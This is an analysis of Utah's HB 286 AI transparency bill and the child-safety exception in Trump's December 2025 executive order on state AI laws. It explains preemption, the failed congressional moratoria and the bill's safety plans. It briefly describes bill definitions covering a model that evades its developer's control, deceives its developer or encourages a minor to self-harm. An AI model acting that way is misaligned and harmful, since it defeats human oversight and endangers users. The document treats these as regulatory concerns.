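# Utah HB 286 and the child-safety carve-out in Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws

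## The dispute and the background needed to follow it

On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" ("the order"). He directed several federal agencies to act against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. He also told two White House advisers to prepare a recommendation to Congress for a federal AI law that would override conflicting state laws, with some exceptions. Under one exception, the carve-out in section 8(b)(i), the advisers may not propose overriding otherwise lawful state AI laws relating to "child safety protections" (Federal Register, 2025).

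Nine weeks later, on February 12, 2026, the White House came out against Utah's HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act. The bill, which had a Republican sponsor, would have required the largest AI developers to publish plans for protecting children who use their chatbots and for managing catastrophic risks. The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which handles the president's relations with state and local governments, declared itself "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable" in a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026).

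Critics argue that Trump contradicted himself by promising to leave state child-safety laws alone and then pressing Utah's legislature to drop one. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman and the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said that the administration had paid "lip service" to protecting children online and that the memo showed what it would do in practice. KUER (2026), a public radio station in Salt Lake City, also noted in its report on the memo that Trump had made an exception for child safety in December.

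### What can override a state law

Preemption occurs when valid federal law displaces state law. It rests on the US Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law prevail when the two conflict. Congress can expressly bar states from regulating a subject at all, or from regulating it differently from the federal government. Even if a statute contains no such bar, courts will set aside a state law if nobody could obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Congress can also include a savings clause, which keeps named kinds of state law in force. For instance, a federal AI statute could displace state rules on how companies test their models but preserve state rules on children's chatbots.

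A federal agency can preempt state law too, but only within the powers Congress gave it. If the Federal Communications Commission issued an AI rule that its statutes do not authorize, the rule would not preempt any state law.

An executive order is weaker still, because it directs the executive branch, and state legislatures are not part of that branch. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against Harry Truman's order to seize the country's steel mills, holding that the president's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. Some executive orders have legal force outside the government because a statute lets the president make rules on the subject, but Trump cited no such statute for displacing state AI laws. He invoked the Constitution and the laws of the United States in general terms, and he wrote that his administration "must act with the Congress" to get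 a national standard.

What he could do without Congress was direct the people who work for him, and most of the order consists of such directions:

- Lawsuits. The attorney general was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. A judge decides these cases, and the government has to show that the state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with federal regulations that already exist, or is unlawful for some other reason.
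- Money. The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state AI laws (Trump did not define the word) and to make states that have them ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies were to look into similar conditions on their own grants. A funding condition leaves the state law in force but makes it expensive to keep.
- Agency action. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when existing federal law on deceptive practices already preempts state rules that make AI models alter truthful outputs.

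The list also includes the recommendation to Congress, the only item that could lead to a new federal statute.

HB 286 never became law. A Utah bill becomes law once both chambers of the legislature have passed it and the governor has signed it or let it take effect unsigned, or once two thirds of each chamber have overridden a veto. Until then nobody has to obey it, so there is nothing for federal law to preempt or for the Justice Department to sue over. The White House can still urge legislators to vote a bill down without any special legal authority, as a company or trade association can.

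### Two failed attempts in Congress

Trump turned to an executive order after Congress had failed twice in 2025 to block state AI laws by statute.

The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium that House Republicans put into H.R. 1, the tax and spending package known as the "One Big Beautiful Bill". The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* quotes the text, which would have stopped states and localities from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The ban covered existing laws as well as new ones. The House passed the package by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, 2025 (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, 2025). Members were voting on the whole package, including its tax and immigration measures, so the result is weak evidence of how many wanted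 the moratorium itself.

The Senate voted separately on the moratorium. By then, its opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected in part that the Senate's text would undermine state laws protecting children online. She negotiated a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws. The deal fell apart during the Senate's long voting session on the bill, and Blackburn joined Democrat Maria Cantwell and others in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium.

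The amendment passed 99 to 1 early on July 1, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described the result as a loss for Silicon Valley leaders and for the White House officials who had pushed the moratorium, including technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios. Accounts differ on how long the moratorium would have lasted. The law firm Fisher Phillips gives five years, while the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* gives ten, which fits better with the collapse of the compromise.

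The second attempt never reached a vote. In November 2025 Trump publicly urged Congress to pass a federal AI standard, either as a separate bill or as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress treats as must-pass. Sacks led a late push to get preemption into the defense bill, according to Fisher Phillips. Several Republicans objected again. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called it "a terrible provision", and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia argued that states must keep the right to make their own AI laws, as Quartz reported. On December 2 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). He added that Republican leaders were still looking at other places. Trump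 signed the order nine days later.

The administration's main argument throughout was that complying with many different state rules is costly. In the order's opening section, Trump complained of a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. A large company can pay lawyers to track fifty sets of rules, but a new one may not be able to. He also complained that some states push companies to build ideological bias into their models and that some regulate conduct beyond their own borders. Colorado was the only state he named.

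Opponents of preemption reply that Congress has not produced a national standard, so blocking state laws would leave many harms without any rule. The patchwork argument is also weaker when states copy one another. Axios' *Scoop*, the first report on the February memo, noted that HB 286 echoed a California transparency law and that the two could together amount to a national standard in practice. Sacks had criticized the California law for adding to the patchwork. But if several states adopted much the same rule, the remaining complaint would be more about who sets the rule than about differences between states.

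The carve-out was probably included because concern for children had made preemption harder to defend. In *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities*, Carson (2026) calls Trump's pledge to protect children and other groups "a political concession", made after a backlash from child-safety advocates, artists and state lawmakers helped defeat both attempts in Congress. Carson campaigns against the administration's AI policy and is inferring its motives from outside, but the sequence of events fits his account. Blackburn had objected on behalf of state child-safety laws in the summer, and an exception for such laws answered her objection and gave Republican governors and legislators one less reason to resist.

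Utah, a heavily Republican state, shows some sign of the same pressure. In a January 2026 poll that the Deseret News obtained, 61% of Utah voters opposed Trump's order against state AI legislation, and more than 90% supported each component of HB 286. Two groups that favor AI safety legislation, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, commissioned the poll, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

### The people involved

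David Sacks was the White House's Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, or "AI czar", when Trump signed the order and when the February memo went out. The order required the holder of that post and the president's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, to jointly prepare the recommendation to Congress. Carson blames Sacks for the memo, although it bears only the name of the Office of Intergovernmental Affairs.

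Sacks gave up the post in March 2026 because, as a special government employee, he was limited to 130 days of service. He became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the president's council of science and technology advisers (Mitchell, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, 2026). He seems to have kept his influence, since CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him in September as a top Trump adviser on AI. In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, AI czar (Duster, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026).

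Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of HB 286, is a Republican state representative from Herriman and a former Google employee. He entered the Utah House in 2025 and became known in his first year for an online privacy law. He did not present the bill as a challenge to Trump, telling the Deseret News in January, "We want to work with the administration and not fight it." In June 2026 he beat an incumbent state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary, and in November he had about 55% of the vote for the seat in preliminary results. KSL's *From Tonga to Utah's Capitol* lists protecting children online among his priorities for the Senate, where he is due to serve from January 2027.

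Michael McKell, a Republican from Spanish Fork, sponsored HB 286 in the Senate. In 2026 he was assistant majority whip, the fourth-ranking post in the majority's leadership. In November his colleagues chose him as majority whip for the legislature that convenes on January 19, 2027, as The Salt Lake Tribune reported in *'We've got to do a better job'* (2026).

Kirk Cullimore, a Republican from Sandy, was the Senate majority leader, and the Deseret News called him the state's "go-to guru on AI policy". He had voiced part of the White House's objection to HB 286 before it sent its memo in February. In January he told the paper that Utah should keep a "super light touch" on AI development, that the bill reached into how companies build future models, and that it could "conflict with the intent of the executive order". He wanted changes to the bill but did not call it dead. Cullimore has since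 lost his seat to Democrat Shana Anderson and conceded on November 6, according to KSL's *Cullimore concedes Utah Senate race to Democrat*. Chris Wilson of Logan will succeed him as majority leader.

Spencer Cox, a Republican, has been governor of Utah since January 2021, and his current term runs until January 2029. If both chambers had passed HB 286, he would have had to decide whether to sign a bill the White House opposed.

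## What the order says about child safety, and where the exception applies

The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) mentions children twice in its nine sections. In section 1, on the order's purpose, Trump wrote that the national framework he wants from Congress should "ensure that children are protected". The other mention is the carve-out in section 8(b)(i). The sections on lawsuits, grants and agency rules contain no exception for child safety.

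Section 1 describes what a federal law should achieve, and Congress could achieve it by writing federal rules for children's chatbots that replace every state's rules. Section 1 therefore doesn't help a state that wants to keep its own child-safety law. The carve-out does address who makes the rules, but it helps such a state only by limiting what the White House asks of Congress.

### What each section requires

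The dates below count from the signing on December 11, 2025.

| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline | Exception for child safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney general | Set up the AI Litigation Task Force | January 10, 2026 | None |
| 4 | Secretary of commerce | Publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws that names the onerous ones | March 11, 2026 | None |
| 5(a) | Secretary of commerce | Issue a notice of the conditions for remaining broadband money | March 11, 2026 | None |
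| 5(b) | All agencies | Determine whether they may attach similar conditions to discretionary grants | None | None |
| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce names the onerous laws | None |
| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Issue a policy statement on state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs | March 11, 2026 | None |
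| 8 | Special Advisor for AI and Crypto; president's science and technology adviser | Prepare the legislative recommendation | None | Yes, in 8(b)(i) |

Section 2 only states, in one sentence, a policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Sections 3 and 4 require the Task Force and the Commerce Department to judge state laws against that sentence, which doesn't mention children. Sections 5(b) and 8(a) refer instead to the policy of the order as a whole. Since section 1 mentions protecting children as a goal, a lawyer could argue that it is part of that broader policy. That argument is harder to make for sections 3 and 4.

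The order lets the Task Force sue over any state law that is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment", so a law on children's chatbots is as open to suit as any other.

The Commerce Department's evaluation is broader, because a law can be onerous without being unlawful. The secretary must consult Sacks's office and three other White House advisers. The evaluation must at least identify laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may force developers or deployers to disclose information in a way that would violate the Constitution. The secretary may also name state laws that promote AI innovation, but Trump made no similar provision for laws that protect children. The evaluation covers only "existing" laws, which excluded pending bills like HB 286, and was not due until about four weeks after the February memo.

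Section 5(a) puts at risk a state's "non-deployment" funds from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment program, roughly what remains once the state has paid for building its networks. Section 5(b) covers discretionary grants from every agency and raises the possibility of making them conditional on a state "not enacting" an AI law that conflicts with the order. Of the instructions on lawsuits and money, only this one could put pressure on a state before it passes a law. A state that already has such a law could qualify for the grants by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period.

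A valid federal disclosure standard under section 6 could override state disclosure rules, including those that require AI companies to publish information about children's safety.

Section 7 can also affect child-safety bills. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Well, At Least the Anti-States' Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws*, written for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, gives the example of a bill that forbids chatbots to give minors accurate information about a method of suicide. Technically, such a bill requires a model to alter a truthful output. Pfefferkorn did not expect the administration to challenge it, but she based this on the carve-out, which is in a different section.

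Under Section 9(c), which is standard language in executive orders, the order creates no right that a party could enforce against the federal government in court. If the advisers had proposed preempting every state child-safety law, there would have been political consequences, but Utah could not have sued to hold them to the carve-out. Trump can also amend or revoke the order at any time.

### The wording of the carve-out

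The exception was a late addition. A draft of the order leaked on November 20, 2025, and then apparently stalled, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), until Trump and Sacks posted on December 8 that Trump would sign an order within days. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) attributes the delay to opposition from many members of Congress, including Republicans. Moore & Van Allen compared the two texts and noted that the leaked version had a more combative tone and no exceptions. The drafters put the exceptions only in section 8, although one line in section 9 could have applied them to the whole order. This suggests that they meant the concession to be limited, but they were working quickly and may not have thought the placement through.

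In the final text, the recommendation "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws relating to" child safety protections, data center infrastructure, state governments' own use of AI, and "other topics as shall be determined". The order doesn't specify who determines those other topics. It also has no definitions section, so the carve-out's terms are open to dispute.

On a narrow reading, "shall not propose preempting" limits only what Sacks and Kratsios may put in their recommendation. They could leave child safety out of it and then support a bill from a member of Congress that preempts state age checks for chatbots. They also had no duty to ask for a savings clause. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, an article critical of the administration, says that under the carve-out Sacks will instruct Congress not to preempt state child-safety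 laws. That overstates it, since an adviser can refrain from proposing something without advising against it. On a broad reading, the phrase shows what the administration wants. If its own advisers may not ask Congress to override a state's age check, it would be odd for the Justice Department to challenge the same age check in court.

"Otherwise lawful" means lawful apart from any preemption. A state ban on using AI to make sexual abuse images of real children is in little danger because, as Pfefferkorn points out, making such images with a computer has been a federal crime for almost three decades. A law requiring age checks for chatbots is a harder case. Opponents have challenged many state laws on online platforms under the First Amendment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media*, and the Supreme Court has recognized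 that both minors and adults have a right to share and receive speech online. If the exception is read narrowly, an official who believes that the age-check law violates the First Amendment can treat it as unlawful and propose preempting it. If the exception is read broadly, the law is lawful until a court strikes it down. Trump did not specify whose judgment counts in section 8, whereas in section 3 he named the attorney general's.

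"Relating to" is probably the most generous phrase of the four. *The Inconsistent State of U.S. Tech Policy* (2026), from the nonprofit Family Online Safety Institute, calls the similar phrase "relates to" an expansive standard in federal bills that would preempt state laws on child safety and privacy. That breadth hurts the states in those bills but helps them in the carve-out, where the phrase describes what the advisers must leave alone.

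It does not settle what happens to a law that covers several subjects. Adams (2025), in *As Washington Looks for Way to Pass AI Regulation Moratorium*, describes a Texas example, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. It is a general AI law, and one of its provisions bars people from developing or distributing systems that produce deepfake child pornography. There are at least three ways to apply the carve-out to it:

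- The whole act relates to child safety because part of it does, so the advisers may not propose preempting any of it.
- The act is mainly about other things, so the carve-out does not apply.
- Each provision counts separately. The advisers must leave the ban on child images alone but may propose preempting the rest.

The third approach seems the most workable, though the text does not require it. The first would let a state shield any AI law by adding a paragraph about children, and the second would sacrifice a real protection because of where the legislature put it. The same problem arises for a disclosure law with one chapter on minors and another on catastrophic risks. Arroyo, summarizing the order for the legal publication Lawfare, paraphrased the exception as covering state laws "aimed at" child safety. A law with two aims fits that wording less easily than it fits the order's phrase,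 "relating to".

"Child safety protections" could mean only rules against sexual abuse and exploitation, or it could include anything that keeps minors from harm, such as rules on chatbots that encourage self-harm. Pfefferkorn suspects that the drafters chose broad wording on purpose, to cover online child-safety bills in general as well as bans on abuse images. The ordinary meaning of the words supports her. It is also debatable whether a disclosure law, which makes companies publish information, is a "protection" at all. On a narrow reading, an age check protects a child directly, while a published plan only tells the public what a company intends to do. The counterargument is that a company that has to publish its plan, and then follow it, will probably take more care.

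Section 8(a) calls for preempting "State AI laws", which may not include laws about harmful content in general, even if they sometimes apply to content that AI has produced. Texas's SCOPE Act, for example, seeks to protect minors from content that promotes suicide, eating disorders, grooming and other harms, as Adams describes it. If such a law is not an AI law, section 8(a) would not cover it, and the state would not need the carve-out.

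A single law can fall under both the carve-out and section 4. Suppose a state requires AI companies to publish how they test their chatbots for risks to minors. The law relates to child safety, so the advisers cannot propose preempting it if it is otherwise lawful. But it also compels developers to disclose information, and the Commerce Department might conclude that this violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it.

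If a court agreed, the law would no longer be "otherwise lawful" and would lose the carve-out. Until then, Commerce could list the law based on its own view. The state could lose broadband money and face a lawsuit over the law, even though the advisers still could not propose preempting it. The order does not resolve this overlap or give the carve-out priority.

### What Sacks promised

Sacks gave his first public assurance in a post on X on December 8, three days before the signing. He was answering Republican politicians, including Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, who were worried about losing the power to protect their residents. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group, reported that he acknowledged states could still regulate for child safety. The law firm Covington summarized the post more narrowly, saying Sacks wrote that preemption would not apply to "generally applicable"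 state laws, such as those against child sexual abuse material. Generally applicable laws apply whether or not anyone used AI, so an age check written specifically for chatbots would not qualify.

The carve-out Trump signed is wider than that, since it covers state *AI* laws relating to child safety. But Sacks also argued in the post that when companies develop a model in one state, train it in another and deliver it over national networks, this is "clearly interstate commerce" and a matter for the federal government. If officials applied that theory strictly, they could regard many state chatbot rules as unconstitutional. Few of those rules would then count as "otherwise lawful", which would narrow the carve-out.

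The statement critics quote most is one Sacks made at the signing ceremony, which began at 6:05 p.m. on December 11 in the Oval Office, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025). He told Trump and reporters that the order provided tools to push back on the most onerous state regulations, but that the administration would not push back on all of them: "kid safety, we're going to protect. We're not pushing back on that." The quotation is from Wichita Liberty's *Trump Signs Executive Order Centralizing AI Regulation Under Federal Control*, which draws on a published transcript. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, gives nearly the same words.

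In context, Sacks's promise was broader than section 8(b)(i). He was talking about the tools for pushing back on states, mainly the lawsuits and funding conditions, and the order has no child-safety exception for either. He also did not limit the promise to laws already in force. In the same remarks he complained of more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures, of which he said over 100 had passed, so a listener could reasonably have taken "kid safety" to include bills. But he was speaking briefly at a ceremony, gave no definition, and did not say what would happen to a bill that dealt with both children and something else he disliked.

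The Reuters report carried in Arab News' *Trump signs order aimed at curbing state AI laws* (2025) paraphrased Sacks as saying that the administration would not oppose rules on AI and children's safety. The White House later used the word "oppose" about HB 286, so the February memo appears to directly contradict this version of the promise. But "oppose" was the reporter's word, and Sacks had said "pushing back". The difference in meaning is small, but an accusation that he broke his word would be more accurate if it quoted him directly.

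Sacks was more specific on December 16, in a radio interview published as Hugh Hewitt's *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI* (2025). After Hewitt read out section 3 and asked about working with the Justice Department's lawyers, Sacks replied that he would meet with the Task Force to find the "most egregious examples" of state laws. He then added, unprompted, that there were areas where "we will not challenge the states", such as child safety, and that the order listed them.

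Section 8(b) contains the only such list in the order. So the official whom Trump had put in charge of the recommendation, and whom the Task Force was to consult, was publicly treating that list as a limit on lawsuits as well. This is the best evidence that the administration's policy was to read the carve-out broadly. The official's statement cannot change the order's text, and it did not come from the attorney general, who decides on lawsuits. But it makes it harder for the White House to argue that the exception applied only to a proposal to Congress.

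In the same interview, Sacks called SB 53, the California transparency law that HB 286 echoed, "burdensome in and of itself" because it makes companies file reports about their models. He said this within a few minutes of promising to spare state child-safety rules, but he did not discuss a law that contained both child-safety and reporting rules.

Sacks also told Hewitt that he had held a call with governors and their staffs the week before to explain what was and wasn't in the order. In NEPC's *Tomorrow's Mess*, a December 2025 blog post, Casey Mock, who teaches technology policy at Duke University, wrote that Sacks seemed to be deliberately misinforming governors, particularly Republicans, that the order exempted child safety. Mock based this on talks with governors' offices. Mock is right about the order's text, and what Sacks told Hewitt matches the description Mock objected to. The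 charge that Sacks meant to mislead is weaker, because Mock did not name the offices or quote anything Sacks told them. Sacks may have been describing how he intended to use the order.

The White House was more cautious in its fact sheet than Sacks was. *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) affirms a commitment to children's "dignity, privacy, and safety" and cites the Take It Down Act, a federal law against nonconsensual intimate images that Trump signed in May 2025. It does not mention the carve-out, so a state official who relied on it would not have learned whether states could keep their own child-protection laws.

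### How lawyers and advocates read the exception

Readers of the order disagreed within days about how far the exception went. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an advocacy group that had opposed any such order, read the exception narrowly in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI … What Does it Mean?*. Its lawyers warned of a circulating "narrative" that the order left state child-safety laws untouched. They said the exception applied only to section 8, so a state could still be sued or lose "potentially hundreds of millions of dollars" if the Commerce Department or the Task Force found its law too burdensome. They also noted that the commerce secretary had to consult the White House's AI advisers but no child-safety advocates.

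The group added that Congress remained free to preempt child-safety laws. It said the House had just advanced 11 bills that could displace state laws on children's online safety. Its reading of the order's structure was the most accurate of the early ones. The group was also campaigning, asking supporters to write to the Justice and Commerce departments, so it had reason to stress the danger. It did not claim that either department planned to target child-safety laws.

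Some law firms gave their clients a more reassuring reading. Moore & Van Allen wrote that the order "does make it clear" that state laws on child safety would not face a preemption challenge, and that laws "specifically tailored" to the exempt areas were unlikely to meet resistance from the administration. The first claim misreads the text, since nothing in section 3 stops the Task Force from arguing that a child-safety law conflicts with federal regulations. The second is a forecast that doesn't extend to a law covering both children's chatbots and catastrophic risks, because such a law is not specifically tailored to child safety.

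Fenwick's *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States* makes a similar mistake. It quotes Sacks's promise and cites section 8(b) as confirmation that the order as a whole does not propose preempting child-safety laws, but that section limits only the legislative recommendation. Sacks's remarks seem to have shaped how even lawyers read the order. Morrison Foerster more accurately described the exceptions as limits on the call for legislation.

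The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, focused more on how the administration should use the order than on what the text allowed. Its *An America First Federal AI Framework* supported the order but urged the executive branch to aim lawsuits and funding conditions at "only the most egregious state excesses", meaning laws like Colorado's that, in its view, force ideology into AI systems. The institute wanted to protect child-safety and transparency laws, and it praised Utah and Arkansas for measures of both kinds.

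The institute argued that a transparency rule lets the public see what values and outputs a company has chosen for its models, without dictating those choices. This is advice and doesn't affect what the order's words mean, but it shows that a person could support Trump's order and still think the administration should leave alone a state law requiring AI companies to publish information about child safety.

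Pfefferkorn, who was critical of the order, made the most detailed case for reading the exception broadly. She accepted that section 8(b) "nominally" modifies only section 8(a), but she expected officials to treat its list as policy for the other sections too, and gave three reasons.

Her first reason was that state bans on AI-made abuse images do not conflict with the policy in section 2. Prosecutors mostly enforce these bans against the people who make or share the images, so the bans place little burden on AI developers. This argument is convincing for those bans, but it does not apply to laws that put duties on the developers themselves, such as a requirement to publish a safety plan for chatbots.

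She also thought that suing states over child protection would be politically foolish, because hardly anyone wants to be seen opposing it. Her last reason was that the government lacks the staff to challenge every state AI law. Dozens of states have laws on AI-made abuse images, and the exceptions let officials set whole subjects aside. Both are good reasons to expect few lawsuits, but weaker reasons to expect little lobbying, since a message to a state legislature takes little staff time and attracts less attention than a federal suit against a child-protection law.

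Pfefferkorn concluded from this that states could probably turn to the risks chatbots pose to children "without drawing White House ire". She expected the administration to concentrate on "big-picture AI governance laws" like those of Colorado and California. She did not consider a bill that combined the two subjects, as HB 286 did.

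## What HB 286 would have required

HB 286 would have added a chapter to the Utah Code covering children's safety and catastrophic risk, with mostly the same rules for both. Fiefia unveiled the bill in January 2026. On January 27, a House committee voted 8–0 to replace his text with a first substitute (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). That version, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have taken effect on May 6, 2026.

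The bill would have required the largest AI companies to write, publish and follow safety plans, and to report serious incidents to the state. The companies would have chosen the precautions themselves. Most AI companies had already voluntarily promised to create such plans, according to the announcement in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* (2026), and the bill would have made them a legal duty for the largest ones.

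### Which companies and chatbots it covers

HB 286 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. Nearly all of the bill's duties apply only to large frontier developers. Revenue from any business counts, so a technology giant with a small AI division easily meets the revenue threshold.

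The child-safety duties apply to a large frontier developer that operates a covered chatbot. A chatbot is covered if it holds humanlike conversations with ordinary people, minors are foreseeably likely to use it, and it has at least 1 million monthly active users. The bill doesn't specify whether those users must be in Utah. The state has about 3.5 million residents, so a Utah-only count would exclude most chatbots.

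If a company has ever trained a frontier model, its child protection plan has to include covered chatbots that run on smaller, cheaper models, which companies often use. The public safety plan concerns only frontier models.

These thresholds leave out many companies:

- A start-up that has trained a frontier model but earns less than $500 million does not have to publish either plan. It still may not mislead the public about the risks or punish whistleblowers, although the bill's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.
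- A large company that has never trained a frontier model, such as a retailer with a shopping assistant built on another firm's model, has no duties at all.
- A university is exempt to the extent that it uses frontier models exclusively for academic research.
- A large frontier developer whose chatbot has fewer than 1 million monthly users, or is unlikely to attract minors, needs a public safety plan but no child protection plan.

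The bill defines a minor as anyone under 18 and has no clause limiting it to events in Utah. Read literally, it would have required a company to tell Utah about an incident involving a child in Ohio. A court might well have read it more narrowly, but the wording left the bill open to one of Trump's complaints in the order, that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders.

### The two plans

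The public safety plan deals with catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The harm must also come about in one of these ways:

- The model helps someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
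- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful activity of the federal government.

The bill defines a child safety risk as a material and foreseeable risk that a developer's model, as part of the developer's own chatbot, will behave toward a minor in a way that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing harm if a human did it. The harm can be death, bodily injury (including through self-harm) or severe emotional distress, and harm to one child is enough to meet the definition.

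The bill uses a comparison with a human because the law does not treat software as having intentions. A court would have to imagine a person sending the same messages and ask whether that person consciously ignored a serious risk. Courts are used to judging people this way, but recklessness depends on what the person knew, and the bill does not specify what the imagined person knows about the child. For example, if a 15-year-old never mentions her age, it is unclear whether the court should assume the imagined person knows it.

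The definition also leaves out much of what parents worry about. Collecting a child's data, keeping a child online until 3 a.m., and engaging in romantic role-play with a 13-year-old are not child safety risks under the bill unless the behavior would count as causing injury or severe distress.

A large frontier developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic in its plan:

| Topic | Public safety plan | Child protection plan |
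|---|---|---|
| Standards | How it uses national, international and industry standards | Same |
| Assessment | How it sets and checks thresholds for dangerous capabilities | How it assesses child safety risks |
| Mitigation | How it reduces the risks it finds | Same |
| Outside evaluators | How it uses third parties to check risks and safeguards | Same |
| Updates | When it revises the plan | Same |
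| Incidents | How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | How it identifies and responds to child safety incidents |
| Internal governance | How it makes sure its staff carry out the plan | Same |
| Deployment decisions | How it reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house | Not required |
| Cybersecurity | How it protects the weights of unreleased models | Not required |
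| Internal use | How it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models | Not required |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Such theft has little to do with children's conversations, so it makes sense that the child protection plan does not cover it. It is harder to explain why the bill does not require a company to say how child-safety findings affect its decision to launch a model. When Fiefia presented the bill to the committee, he blamed a teenager's death on a company that had rushed out a model to keep up with a competitor.

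Before putting a new or substantially modified model into a covered chatbot, a large frontier developer would have had to publish summaries of its child-safety assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under the plan. HB 286 would have required the same kinds of summaries about catastrophic risk before the developer released a new or substantially modified frontier model. The drafters may have expected some companies to use no outside evaluators, since the bill would have made companies state the extent of outside involvement.

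A company could have changed either plan at any time, even to weaken a safeguard. If the change was material, the company would have had to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

### Shared duties and penalties

HB 286 would have barred frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic or child safety risks, or from leaving out material facts in a misleading way. It would also have barred large frontier developers from misleading people about whether they were following their plans. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith would have been exempt.

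The bill would have let companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They would have had to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allowed, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

#### Reports to the state

HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to report safety incidents to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days of discovering them. This would have covered child safety incidents, in which a covered chatbot behaves toward a minor in the harmful ways described above. It would also have covered "critical safety incidents", which include the theft or accidental release of a frontier model's weights, a catastrophe that the model contributed to, and some cases in which a developer loses control of a model or the model deceives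 it.

HB 286 would have required a company to alert the police or another public safety agency within 24 hours of discovering a critical safety incident that could soon kill or seriously injure someone. This rule would not have applied to child safety incidents. If a company had discovered that its chatbot was encouraging a child to attempt suicide that night, the bill would have given it 15 days to tell the state and would not have required it to alert anyone else. The company would have had to act faster only if its own plan or another law required it to.

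HB 286 would also have required large frontier developers to send the office a summary, every three months or on another schedule the office accepted, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It would not have required a similar periodic report on risks to children.

The state could treat incident reports and these summaries as protected records, so the public might never see them. From November 2027 the office would give a legislative committee a yearly report with anonymized totals and suggested changes to the law.

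#### Whistleblowers

The bill would have protected employees of any frontier developer who told the state office about a violation, or about a specific and substantial threat to public safety or to a minor's health or safety. It would also have protected those who used their company's internal reporting process. Large frontier developers would have had to let employees report anonymously and give them monthly updates.

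An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs. An employee who knowingly or recklessly makes a false report loses this protection and may have to pay the employer's legal fees.

#### Federal rules and court challenges

If the federal government adopts reporting requirements that are substantially equivalent or stricter, the Utah office may, but does not have to, set up an alternative way to comply. Because the clause is in the section on incident reporting, it probably does not extend to the plans. Model Republic wrote that the bill "explicitly paves the way for a federal AI framework", but this overstates the clause, which would only spare companies some duplicate reporting.

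The bill was also severable, so if a court had struck down one part, such as the rules on catastrophic risk, the rest would have stayed in force, including the child protection plan.

#### Penalties

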